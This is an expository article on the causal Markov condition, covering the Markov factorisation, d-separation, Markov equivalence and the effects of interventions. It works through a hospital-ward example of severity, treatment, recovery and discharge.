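# The Causal Markov Condition and the Factorisation of Joint Distributions When Mechanisms Are Probabilistic

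## Causal graphs, mechanisms and conditional independence

The causal Markov condition links the causal relations among a set of variables to their probabilities. Under this condition, each variable is probabilistically independent, given its direct causes, of every other variable in the set that it does not affect. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers use the condition to work out which correlations to expect from a causal hypothesis, and to infer causes from correlations in data.

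If every effect is fully determined by its causes, and the background factors vary independently of one another, the causal Markov condition is a theorem. If some effects remain a matter of chance even when all their causes are present, the proof needs an extra premise about how chance outcomes in different parts of a system relate to each other. Philosophers still disagree about whether that premise is true.

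### A hospital ward with four variables

A variable is a feature whose value can differ from case to case. For example, four variables, each with the value 0 or 1, can describe a patient on a hospital ward. Severity S is 1 if the patient has a severe form of the disease and 0 if the patient has a mild form. Treatment T is 1 if the patient gets the drug, recovery R is 1 if the patient recovers, and discharge D is 1 if the patient leaves the ward within the month.

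A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The ward's graph has four arrows. S → T is included because doctors consider severity when deciding whom to treat, and S → R and T → R are included because the disease and the drug both affect recovery. The fourth arrow is R → D. No path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so this is a directed acyclic graph. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so the parents of R are S and T, and the only parent of D is R. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward, so the descendants of T are R and D. (By a common convention, each variable also counts as its own descendant.) Severity has no parents and is exogenous, meaning that the model does not represent its causes.

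Whether a cause is direct depends on the chosen variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from Y to Z means roughly that Y makes some difference to Z through a process that no other variable in the set mediates. If we add the concentration of the drug in the blood as a fifth variable, treatment may become an indirect cause of recovery. Missing arrows also represent substantive claims. The lack of an arrow from T to D means that the drug can affect discharge only through recovery.

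A graph leaves out how strong the influences are and how they combine. One drug might work only in the presence of a second, or the two might work separately, and the picture would be the same in both cases. The rest of the information lies in the mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule that fixes a variable's value, or the probabilities of its values, for each setting of its parents. With two-valued variables it fits in a short table of conditional probabilities, where P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is P(A and B) divided by P(B). For the ward the numbers are these:

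| Variable | Setting of its parents | Probability that it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity S | (no parents) | 0.5 |
| Treatment T | S = 0 | 0.2 |
| | S = 1 | 0.8 |
| Recovery R | S = 0, T = 0 | 0.7 |
| | S = 0, T = 1 | 0.9 |
| | S = 1, T = 0 | 0.2 |
| | S = 1, T = 1 | 0.5 |
| Discharge D | R = 0 | 0.1 |
| | R = 1 | 0.9 |

The drug raises the probability of recovery from 0.7 to 0.9 in mild cases and from 0.2 to 0.5 in severe ones.

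### Chance in the world and causes left out

A mechanism is deterministic when every entry in its table is 0 or 1. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, give the example of an electrical "and" gate, whose output line X3 carries current exactly when both input lines, X1 and X2, do. The inputs to a deterministic mechanism can still be random. In this example, X1 is live on 50 per cent of trials and X2 on 40 per cent, independently of each other, so X3 is live on 20 per cent.

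Suppose that X2 is hidden. An observer who records only X1 and X3 finds that the output, X3, is live on 40 per cent of the trials on which X1 is live, and on none of the others. The observer's table for X3 given X1 therefore contains the entry 0.4, even though the gate is deterministic. Spirtes and colleagues call such a structure pseudo-indeterministic, meaning that it becomes deterministic when the right variables are added, none of which is an effect of the original variables or a common cause of two of them. A structure is genuinely indeterministic if no such addition would make it deterministic.

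The entry of 0.5 for treated severe cases in the ward could reflect either a variable missing from the model or an objective chance. Half of these patients may carry a strain that the drug kills and half a resistant one, in which case anyone who knew the strain could predict with certainty whether each patient would recover. Or two patients who are alike in every respect, including strain, may still fare differently. Both possibilities give the same table, and data on S, T, R and D alone cannot distinguish them.

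Real cases may well involve both missing variables and indeterminism. Some smokers never develop lung cancer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives both explanations for such imperfect regularities: people differ in their genes and in their exposure to other carcinogens such as asbestos, and physics itself may not be deterministic. On either explanation, most writers in this field take the probabilities to be objective, as frequencies or as propensities (tendencies of a set-up to produce an outcome). So when someone attributes the 0.5 to ignorance, they mean ignorance of a missing variable, and the 0.5 is still not a measure of a doctor's confidence.

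### Conditional independence and the condition itself

The joint distribution of a set of variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values, of which the ward has sixteen. Two variables X and Y are independent when P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y) for all values x and y. Learning the value of one then leaves the probabilities for the other where they were. They are independent given a third variable Z when the same holds within each group of cases that share a value of Z:

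P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z).

The tables alone do not fully determine the joint distribution of the ward. For instance, they give the probability of discharge for patients who recovered, but they do not show whether, among those patients, the formerly severe cases go home less often than the mild ones. If we assume that they do not, and that the drug makes no further difference either, the joint distribution follows by multiplying table entries.

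With that stipulation, severity and discharge are dependent, since 69.2 per cent of mild cases leave within the month, compared with 45.2 per cent of severe ones. But among patients who recovered, the figure is 90 per cent for both mild and severe cases, and among those who did not, it is 10 per cent for both. Recovery therefore *screens off* severity from discharge, meaning that the two are independent given recovery.

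The causal Markov condition generalises this by requiring each variable to be independent of its non-descendants in the causal graph, given its parents. In the ward, the condition places no constraint on severity, which has no non-descendants, or on treatment and recovery, whose only non-descendants are their own parents. Discharge has the non-descendants S, T and R, of which only R is a parent. The condition therefore holds in the ward exactly when D is independent of S and T together, given R, which is the independence already stipulated.

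The causal Markov condition implies only independences. A missing arrow in the graph implies some independence, but an arrow does not guarantee dependence without a separate assumption, called faithfulness.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, restricts the causal Markov condition to sets of variables without hidden common causes. Such sets are called causally sufficient, meaning that they include every common direct cause of two or more of their variables. Spirtes and colleagues make an exception for a common cause that has the same value throughout the population, since a constant cannot produce a correlation. Without this restriction, the condition can fail. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, though neither causes the other. A graph of only these two variables would have no arrow, so the condition would imply that they are independent, which the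 data would contradict. Adding atmospheric pressure, which causes both, resolves the contradiction.

Omitting a common cause can distort an apparent effect without violating the independences that the graph implies. If severity is left out of the ward example, the remaining three variables are no longer causally sufficient, since S acts on both T and R. Yet discharge is still independent of treatment given recovery, so an analyst who checked only for independences would find no fault with the chain T → R → D. The apparent effect of the drug is nevertheless wrong. In the ward as a whole, 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 60 per cent of untreated patients, which makes the drug look slightly harmful. In fact it helps both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mostly to the patients with the worst prospects.

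The variables must also be well chosen, even when the set is causally sufficient. If U is the sum of X and Y, and W is the sum of Y and Z, then U and W will normally be correlated because both contain Y, although neither causes the other and they have no other causal relation. Coarse measurement can also leave variables correlated when we expect independence. Suppose that a finely graded quantity Z is the common cause of X and Y, but we record only whether Z was high or low. Within the "high" group, a larger X may still indicate a higher Z, and so a larger Y, which leaves X and Y correlated. These cases do little to discredit the condition, which was always meant to exclude such variables, but they limit what one can conclude when an expected independence is missing.

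### From Reichenbach to causal graphs

The idea behind the condition goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's unfinished book *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes the central thought: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, one looks for a common cause such as a blown fuse.

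In its exact form, the principle concerns two events A and B that are positively correlated, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), although neither causes the other. Reichenbach held that an earlier event C then causes both. C makes each more probable, and A and B are independent given C and also given the absence of C. Together these conditions entail the correlation, so Reichenbach could regard the common cause as explaining it.

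One of Reichenbach's examples was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so the overall probability for each is 0.17. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights. The true figure is 7.3 per cent, and the food accounts for the whole excess, since the probability that both are ill after a tainted meal is 0.8 × 0.8. The principle does not establish the cause on any single night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, and in the remaining cases they are ill together by coincidence.

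Some correlations in data can be explained without a common cause. Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, discuss the possible explanations for the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes. National wealth may drive both, but the same pattern could arise if someone compiling the data had kept only the countries that fitted it. Reichenbach's principle concerns the underlying probabilities, which a biased sample does not reliably reflect.

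The principle is also rather narrow, since it deals with a pair of events and a single yes-or-no cause. If the pair has two separate common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation that the other produces. The Markov condition avoids this by conditioning on all the parents of a variable. It also covers chains of causes, where the screening variable lies between cause and effect. In an example from Spirtes and colleagues, a child catches chicken pox at a daycare centre, and once she is infected, whether she gets the rash no longer depends on where she was exposed.

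By 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing diagrams of arrows between variables to help calculate correlations. Social scientists adopted the method without agreeing on rules for what to draw. Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin (1984), in *Recursive Causal Models*, set out to standardise it. They defined a causal graph without directed cycles and called the variables with arrows into a given variable its "direct causes". They proved that, when every combination of values has positive probability, a version of the Markov condition is equivalent to a product formula for the joint distribution. Kiiveri and Speed had published versions of the condition two years earlier. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added d-separation, a graphical test for finding every conditional independence that the condition implies.

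Most of the developers of this framework did not at first want to read the arrows as causes. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues recall in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that Pearl doubted this reading because unobserved common causes might lie behind any association in the data. The causal reading became more accepted from about 1990. In their 1993 book, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines made the causal Markov condition an axiom connecting a causal graph with the probabilities that the causal structure generates. They did not define causation, and so gave up Reichenbach's hope of reducing the direction of causation to facts about probability.

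Pearl and Spirtes and colleagues now both use the name "causal Markov condition", but they justify the condition differently. For Pearl it is a theorem about deterministic mechanisms with independent background factors. Pearl thinks that systems above the atomic scale are deterministic, so he takes a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in such a system's probability table as a sign of omitted causes. The condition then holds once the model includes enough variables to make the remaining omitted causes independent. Spirtes and colleagues accept the theorem but treat the condition more as an empirical claim, citing the many electrical, mechanical and chemical devices that satisfy it. They allow that some mechanisms may be genuinely chancy, even on a large scale. For those they simply assume that the same relations between causes and independence hold, with a reservation about certain quantum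 systems.

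## How the graph factorises the joint distribution

In the ward, multiplying table entries gives the whole joint distribution once discharge depends on nothing but recovery. The general rule behind this calculation is the Markov factorisation. For variables X1, …, Xn it reads

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | PA(X1)) × P(X2 | PA(X2)) × … × P(Xn | PA(Xn)),

where PA(Xi) stands for the parents of Xi. A variable without parents contributes its plain probability. For the ward the formula becomes

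P(S, T, R, D) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | S, T) × P(D | R).

The probability that a patient has the severe form, gets the drug, recovers and leaves within the month is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that a patient has the severe form, gets the drug, does not recover and leaves within the month is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The product is a probability distribution whatever numbers between 0 and 1 the tables contain. We can show that the sixteen products add up to 1 by summing over D first. For each value of R, the two entries for D add up to 1, so the factor P(D | R) drops out. Recovery then has no children left, so the same step removes it, then treatment, then severity.

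The product is one of three forms of the Markov condition. In the local form, described earlier, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The global form uses Pearl's graphical test, d-separation. If a set of variables Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given Z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three forms are equivalent when the graph is directed and acyclic. The product is the form to use in calculations, although the local form is closest to what one believes about causes.

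### From the local form to the product, and back

To derive the product from the local form, first number the variables so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. An acyclic graph always allows this. Some variable has no parents, so give it the number 1, delete it from the graph, and repeat with what is left. Next, write the joint distribution with the chain rule of probability:

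P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × … × P(Xn | X1, …, Xn−1).

The chain rule holds for every distribution because it only applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly. (Where a condition has probability zero, the factor can take any value, because an earlier factor is already zero.) In the factor for Xi, the conditioning variables include all of Xi's parents, which have lower numbers, and none of its descendants, which have higher numbers. By the local form, the conditioning variables other than the parents make no difference, and dropping them from each factor gives the Markov factorisation.

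In the ward example, the only ordering that puts parents before their children is S, T, R, D. The chain rule gives P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | S, T) × P(D | S, T, R), and the first three factors already condition each variable on exactly its parents. The Markov condition changes only the last factor, from P(D | S, T, R) to P(D | R).

The way back also takes a few lines. Pick a variable X and sum the product over every descendant of X other than X itself, starting with those that have no children. Each sum is 1, so these factors vanish and leave the joint distribution of X and its non-descendants. Since X has no children among these, it now occurs only in its own factor, P(X | PA(X)), and the other factors multiply to the joint distribution of the non-descendants. Dividing by that gives

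P(X | all non-descendants of X) = P(X | PA(X)),

which is the local form.

The first derivation required only that each variable be independent, given its parents, of the variables with lower numbers, which is less than the local form requires. Yu (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, treats this as a separate "ordered" version of the condition. The two versions are equivalent, although the ordered one looks weaker, because it yields the product and the product yields the full local form. An analyst therefore needs to check the independences along only one convenient numbering.

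### Counting parameters

The joint distribution of four two-valued variables has sixteen probabilities, which must sum to 1, so fifteen of them are free. The ward's tables contain nine free numbers: one for severity (S), two for treatment (T), four for recovery (R) and two for discharge (D). The difference of six comes entirely from discharge, whose table needs two entries because R is its only parent, but would need eight, one for each combination of S, T and R, if S and T could also affect D directly. Each of the six missing parameters corresponds to an equation that the distribution must satisfy, and data could show that the equation does not hold.

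The difference in size between the full joint table and the separate tables grows with the number of variables. Mohan and Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Causal Inference*, use an example with five two-valued variables. The season affects both whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The full table has 32 entries, while the separate tables have 22 in total. Without the redundant entries, these counts fall to 31 and 11 free parameters. With thirty two-valued variables, the full table has 1,073,741,824 entries, but if no variable had more than three parents, 240 free parameters would be enough. This reduction depends on the graph being sparse, since a variable with twenty parents would still need a table with over a million rows.

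### Reading independences off the graph

The local form lists one independence for each variable, and these imply others by the probability calculus. Deriving the others by algebra is laborious in all but small graphs, so d-separation replaces the algebra with an inspection of paths, which may run along the arrows or against them. The result depends on how the arrows meet at each variable between a path's ends.

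In a *chain*, such as S → R → D, the arrows run through the middle variable. Severity and discharge are dependent but become independent given recovery.

In a *fork*, the arrows run outwards from the middle variable, as they do from the tainted food to the illnesses of Reichenbach's two actors. The leading lady is ill on 43 per cent of the nights when the leading man is ill, compared with 17 per cent of all nights. Given that the food was tainted, his illness makes no difference to the probability of hers. The outer variables of a fork are therefore independent given the middle one, as they are in a chain.

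In a *collider*, two arrows meet head to head, and fixing the common effect has the opposite effect: it can make independent causes dependent. In the electrical "and" gate, X1 → X3 ← X2, the two inputs are independent. But among trials where the output is dead, X1 is live half the time when X2 is dead and never when X2 is live, because two live inputs would make the output live.

Conditioning on an effect of the collider can also make the collider's causes dependent, though more weakly. Suppose the gate's output feeds an unreliable lamp, which lights on 90 per cent of trials when the output is live and never when it is dead. On trials when the lamp stays dark, X1 is live 50 per cent of the time if X2 is dead, but only 9 per cent of the time if X2 is live.

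The general definition puts these cases together. A variable is a collider on a path if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. A set of variables Z *blocks* a path if at least one of the following holds:

- the path contains a non-collider that belongs to Z;
- the path contains a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

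Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. In the ward example, R is a collider on S → R ← T but not on S → R → D. Four paths connect discharge (D) to severity (S) or treatment (T): S → R → D, S → T → R → D, T → R → D and T ← S → R → D. R lies on all four and is not a collider on any of them, so it d-separates D from S and T together. The global form of the Markov condition therefore implies the example's only independence, that D is independent of S and T given R.

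Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, apply the d-separation test to a graph with the same shape as the sprinkler graph. Two paths connect the sprinkler and the rain, one through the season and one through the wet pavement. Conditioning on the season alone blocks both. The first path is blocked because the season is a non-collider in the conditioning set, and the second because the wet pavement is a collider and neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent given the season. If we also learn that the pavement is slippery, the second path opens, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider. For example, someone who knows the season, slips on the pavement and finds that the sprinkler was off has good reason to think that it rained.

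The test also shows which variables are worth knowing to predict another. A variable is independent of everything else in the graph given its parents, its children and its children's other parents, a set that Pearl and colleagues call its Markov blanket. For rain, the blanket consists of the season, the wetness of the pavement and the sprinkler, so slipperiness adds no information about rain once these are known. The parents alone are not enough, because the state of the pavement is also evidence about the rain.

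### Why the test is sound

Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, prefers an equivalent test called moralisation, which makes it easier to see why the independences follow from the product. To test whether X and Y are independent given Z, we first keep only X, Y, Z and their ancestors. We then draw a line between any two parents that share a child but have no arrow between them (this "marries" the parents, hence the name) and turn all arrows into plain lines. If every route from X to Y now passes through Z, the independence holds.

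To check whether rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, we remove the pavement variables, because they are not ancestors of rain, the sprinkler or the season. The only remaining path between rain and the sprinkler runs through the season, so they are independent given the season. If we also condition on slipperiness, we must keep its ancestor, the wet pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are both parents of the wet pavement, so we join them with a line, and no set of other variables can separate them in the resulting graph.

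The justification runs as follows. Summing out the variables that are not ancestors removes their factors, as before. Each remaining factor contains one variable and its parents, and in the new diagram all of these are linked to one another. If Z separates X from Y, no factor can contain variables from both sides of Z. The product therefore splits into two parts, one containing only X's side and Z, the other only Y's side and Z:

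P(X's side, Y's side, Z) = g(X's side, Z) × h(Y's side, Z).

A joint distribution of this form makes the two sides independent given Z. The hard part is showing that moralisation and d-separation always agree. *Markov properties for directed acyclic graphs* (Lauritzen, 2003) describes this as the only difficult proof among the subject's basic results. The version in Lauritzen's 1996 textbook needs a small repair.

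According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition*, the condition entails an independence if and only if the corresponding d-separation holds. Pearl and colleagues report the stronger result that for every directed acyclic graph there is a distribution with exactly the independences given by d-separation. A particular distribution may have additional independences, and faithfulness is the assumption that it does not.

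### Zero probabilities and continuous variables

For variables with finitely many values, the three forms are equivalent without any further assumption, even if some combinations of values have probability zero, as Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues showed in *Independence properties of directed Markov fields* (1990). This matters for causal models because deterministic mechanisms rule out some combinations, such as an "and" gate's output being on while one of its inputs is off.

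Testing missing arrows one at a time can mislead when some probabilities are zero. The ward has no arrow from S to D and none from T to D. The pairwise tests check whether D is independent of S given T and R, and whether D is independent of T given S and R. Suppose the doctors treat all severe cases and no mild ones. Then S and T always have the same value, so fixing one fixes the other, and both independences hold trivially even if severe cases go home much later than mild ones with the same outcome. The local form, which requires D to be independent of S and T *together* given R, would correctly fail. Lauritzen notes that the local form implies the pairwise form, while the converse needs positive probabilities.

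For continuous variables, a single value such as a blood pressure of exactly 120 has probability zero, so the tables must be replaced by densities, which measure how concentrated probability is around each value. Lauritzen and colleagues proved that the local and global forms of the Markov condition are equivalent for any joint distribution, and that both are equivalent to the product when the distribution has a density with respect to a product measure (for two ordinary continuous quantities, a density over the plane). If Y is an exact copy of a continuous X, no such density exists, because all the probability lies on a diagonal line, which has zero area. Exact deterministic mechanisms between continuous quantities typically have this result, so the density version of the formula excludes some of the simplest causal models.

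A formulation with Markov kernels also covers distributions that have no density. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution for the effect to each setting of the parents, so it generalises a table with one row per setting. Forré and Mooij define the joint distribution as a product of such kernels and prove the global Markov condition by induction, removing the last variable in the ordering at each step. Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, give a single proof that factorisation and the global Markov condition are equivalent for discrete, continuous and mixed variables. The proof requires a general version of the chain rule, which ensures that several variables can always be generated one after another, each from those already generated. This is possible on standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets and the real line, but not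 on every measurable space. Practically every variable in an applied causal model takes its values in a standard Borel space, so this restriction has little effect on causal modelling. The proof also applies to models that record only which outcomes are possible, without numerical probabilities.

### What the product leaves open

The proof of the factorisation uses the ordering of the variables and their independences, not the fact that the arrows stand for causes. We can have the ordering and the independences without knowing anything about causes.

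In a complete graph, every two variables have an arrow between them. The ward graph has four of the six possible arrows. Adding S → D and T → D makes it complete, and the Markov factorisation then coincides with the chain rule, which is true of every distribution. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* therefore calls the factorisation along a complete graph a tautology and places all the assumptions in the missing arrows. Four variables can be put in 24 orders, each with its own complete graph, and all 24 graphs fit any data on S, T, R and D.

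Graphs with missing arrows are only partly better off. Pearl and colleagues give a recipe for building one from any distribution and any ordering of its variables. Go through the variables in the chosen order, and for each one find a smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones. Draw arrows from the members of that set. The distribution always factorises along the result. If one applies the recipe to the ward in the order D, R, T, S, recovery gets an arrow from discharge, treatment gets one from recovery, and severity gets arrows from both recovery and treatment. The formula is now

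P(S, T, R, D) = P(D) × P(R | D) × P(T | R) × P(S | R, T).

For the severe, treated patient who recovers and goes home, this gives 0.572 × 0.928 × 0.492 × 0.690, again 0.18. Like the original, the reversed graph has nine free parameters and makes D independent of S and T given R. But it is wrong as an account of causes, because it makes going home a cause of recovery and the drug a cause of severe disease.

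Graphs that impose the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990) introduce the idea with three variables in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. The chain A → B → C gives the product P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). By the definition of conditional probability, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A, B) = P(B) × P(A | B), so the same distribution can be written as P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B), which is the product for the fork A ← B → C. Repeating this step for B and C gives the reversed chain A ← B ← C. The only independence these three graphs require is between A and C given B. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to these graphs, because it requires A and C to be independent when B is not given and normally makes them dependent when it is.

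Verma and Pearl proved that two directed acyclic graphs of any size are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two parents are not themselves linked. By this criterion, the ward's graph belongs to a class of eight. Its only collider, R, does not count because its parents, S and T, are linked. In two of the eight graphs, discharge is a cause of recovery. The sprinkler graph is much more tightly constrained. Rain and the sprinkler are not linked and both have arrows into the wet pavement, so those two arrows are fixed. The arrow from wet to slippery is also fixed, since reversing it would create a new collider with unlinked parents. Only the arrows at the season can change, and the class has three members. In one of them, the sprinkler causes the season and the season causes the rain.

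Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as experimentally indistinguishable, which is too strong if "experiment" includes interventions. Their formal definition compares only the distributions that the models can produce without intervention. Someone who could set A directly could see whether B changes, and so whether the arrow runs from A to B.

Assumptions that go beyond the factorisation can also narrow the class. If the order of the variables in time is known and causes precede effects, the distribution determines the graph, provided that there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values has positive probability, and no arrow in the true graph is superfluous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distribution is also enough to orient every arrow if all effects are linear and the independent error terms are not normally distributed. No comparable result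 holds for discrete variables with unrestricted mechanisms.

Dawid concludes from Markov equivalence that when a graph merely represents independences, its arrows have no meaning of their own. They resemble construction lines in an architect's plan, which correspond to nothing in the finished house. Dawid thinks that much of the work on inferring causes from data mistakes these arrows for causal influences. A causal reading is possible but needs separate rules of interpretation, and Dawid doubts that phrases like "direct cause" are clear enough to supply them. Dawid (2010), in *Beware of the DAG!*, had already urged caution about drawing causal conclusions from independences.

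The objection has most force against someone who infers causes from whichever graph fits the data. The causal Markov condition instead applies to a graph whose arrows already represent causal relations, and states that the distribution factorises along that graph. If the arrows are right, each factor describes a mechanism. For example, P(R | S, T) describes how the disease and the drug together produce recovery. In the reversed graph, P(R | D) is an equally correct conditional probability, and 93 per cent of the patients who leave within the month have recovered. But P(R | D) does not describe a mechanism, because sending patients home does not make them recover.

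## What interventions add to the factorisation

In the ward, 58 per cent of treated patients recover. A hospital deciding whether to give the drug to everyone cannot rely on this figure, because doctors now choose whom to treat, and 80 per cent of the patients they choose are severe cases. Treating everyone would replace the doctors' choice with a fixed rule. Pearl writes this action as do(T = 1). It is a hard intervention, meaning one that replaces a variable's mechanism and cuts the variable off from its parents. P(R | T = 1) is the probability of recovery among patients who now get the drug, while P(R | do(T = 1)) is the probability of recovery if everyone got it. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes observing as filtering the samples a system already produces, and intervening as changing the mechanisms that produce them.

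To calculate the distribution after an intervention, we delete the factor for the target variable and keep all the others. The result is the *truncated factorisation*. If the intervention sets Xj to x, then for every combination of values in which Xj = x,

P(X1, …, Xn | do(Xj = x)) = the product of P(Xi | PA(Xi)) over all i except j,

and all other combinations have probability zero. For the ward, this gives

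P(S, R, D | do(T = 1)) = P(S) × P(R | S, T = 1) × P(D | R).

Summing over severity and discharge gives the recovery rates:

P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70,

P(R = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The observed rates combine the same table entries with different weights:

P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58,

P(R = 1 | T = 0) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

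Rates under the intervention weight mild and severe cases by their shares of the whole ward, whereas the observed rates weight them by their shares of the treated or untreated group. This is why the drug appears to lower recovery by 2 percentage points but actually raises it by 25. The drug also raises the share of patients who leave within the month from 46 to 66 per cent.

The truncated factorisation is closely related to the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986 for treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a similar result, the manipulation theorem, in which a new distribution can replace the deleted factor.

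A causal Bayesian network is a graph with a joint distribution that factorises along it and for which the truncated factorisation gives the correct distribution under every intervention on one or more variables. The second requirement is much stronger than the first. The reversed ward graph, in which recovery causes treatment and both cause severity, factorises the same distribution. But if we delete its factor for treatment, P(T | R), the predicted recovery rate stays at the overall 59 per cent whether everyone gets the drug or no one does, while the predicted share of severe cases is 80 per cent if everyone gets it and 20 per cent if no one does. A trial could refute these predictions, but records from the ward as it now runs could not.

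### Why modularity is needed

The truncated factorisation applies factors from the undisturbed ward to a ward in which someone has intervened. This is legitimate only under modularity, the assumption that intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms of all the others unchanged.

The Markov condition does not guarantee modularity, because it constrains one distribution at a time. Suppose treating everyone overstretches the nurses, so that treated patients recover with probability 0.8 in mild cases and 0.4 in severe ones. The new distribution still factorises along the graph, but only 60 per cent of patients recover, whereas the truncated factorisation gives 70 per cent.

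Leaving out a common cause has a similar effect. Without severity, the distribution still factorises along the chain T → R → D before and after the intervention, but the truncated factorisation now gives a recovery rate of 0.58 under do(T = 1). The factor P(R | T) depends partly on whom the doctors treat, so it changes when the hospital overrides their choice. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* that their version of the formula implicitly assumes causal sufficiency.

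Modularity is not enough without the Markov condition either. If someone deliberately taints the food of Reichenbach's two actors, each falls ill with probability 0.8, as after any tainted meal, and the truncated factorisation gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that both do. But if the illnesses were correlated even among people who had eaten tainted food, the true probability might be 0.7. The formula would then be wrong even though the intervention left both mechanisms unchanged.

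Spirtes and colleagues obtain modularity from the Markov condition by applying the condition to a larger graph. In the ward, this means adding a policy variable that records whether the doctors or the hospital decide on treatment, with a single arrow, into T. The policy variable has no causes in the graph, so it is a non-descendant of every other variable. The Markov condition then implies that recovery is independent of the policy given severity and treatment, or in other words that the table for recovery is the same under both policies. The same reasoning covers severity and discharge. Modularity still rests on a substantive assumption, which is now that the policy has no arrow into any variable but T. The overstretched nurses would require an arrow from the policy to R. (Hausman and Woodward argue in the opposite direction, from modularity to the Markov condition.)

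### The Markov condition after an intervention

If a distribution factorises along a graph, the distribution after an intervention on X factorises along the same graph with the arrows into X removed. The new graph is still acyclic, because removing arrows cannot create a cycle. The proof adds one factor to the truncated factorisation, Q(X), which is 1 when X has the chosen value and 0 otherwise. This is a valid factor for X because X has no parents in the new graph. Every other variable keeps its parents and its factor. The distribution after the intervention is therefore a product of one factor per variable along the new graph, and any such product satisfies the local and global Markov conditions. The same argument applies to further interventions.

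The proof also works when Q spreads probability over several values. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) defines an intervention as drawing the variable from a new distribution regardless of its parents. If the variable is treatment and Q is a fair coin toss, the intervention is a randomised trial.

A hard intervention preserves every independence that the original graph implied. Every path in the new graph was already in the old one, and any set of variables that blocked it there still blocks it. The intervention can also create new independences. For example, intervening on treatment removes the arrow S → T, which makes severity and treatment independent. This is why a simple comparison of recovery rates is misleading in the ward's records but correct in a randomised trial.

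Suppose the doctors treated every severe case. The observed distribution would contain no recovery rate for severe cases without the drug, so the hospital could not use it to predict recovery under do(T = 0). *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* assigns probability zero to any combination of values that had probability zero before the intervention. With that rule, the probabilities under do(T = 0) would add up to only 0.5 here. A mechanism must include a recovery probability for untreated severe cases even if none has ever occurred, so it contains more than the observed conditional probabilities.

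The proof does not require deterministic mechanisms, because it treats each factor as a table of probabilities, whatever their source. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) describes the standard construction of a causal Bayesian network, which starts from deterministic equations with independent exogenous variables and then sums those variables out. In Beckers's own models, an equation may allow several values of the effect for the same values of its causes, but an intervention still replaces the target's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Dawid points out that converting probabilistic mechanisms into deterministic ones with error terms leaves the distribution of the modelled variables the same under every intervention, so no experiment on those variables could show which functions and error distributions were correct.

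### Soft interventions and regime nodes

Many actions are *soft* interventions, which change a variable's mechanism without cutting the variable off from its parents. Brouillard and colleagues illustrate the difference with two techniques from genetics. A gene knockout silences a gene completely, so the genes that regulate it no longer influence its activity. A knockdown weakens the gene's activity but leaves it under their influence. For a soft intervention, we replace the target's factor with a new conditional distribution and keep the other factors, so the new joint distribution factorises along the original graph.

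Suppose a new guideline raises the share of mild cases treated from 20 to 50 per cent, and the share of severe cases treated from 80 to 90 per cent. The overall recovery rate rises from 59 to 63.5 per cent. It is now 64.3 per cent among treated patients and 61.7 per cent among untreated ones, so the drug no longer looks harmful, although its effect on mild cases and on severe cases has not changed.

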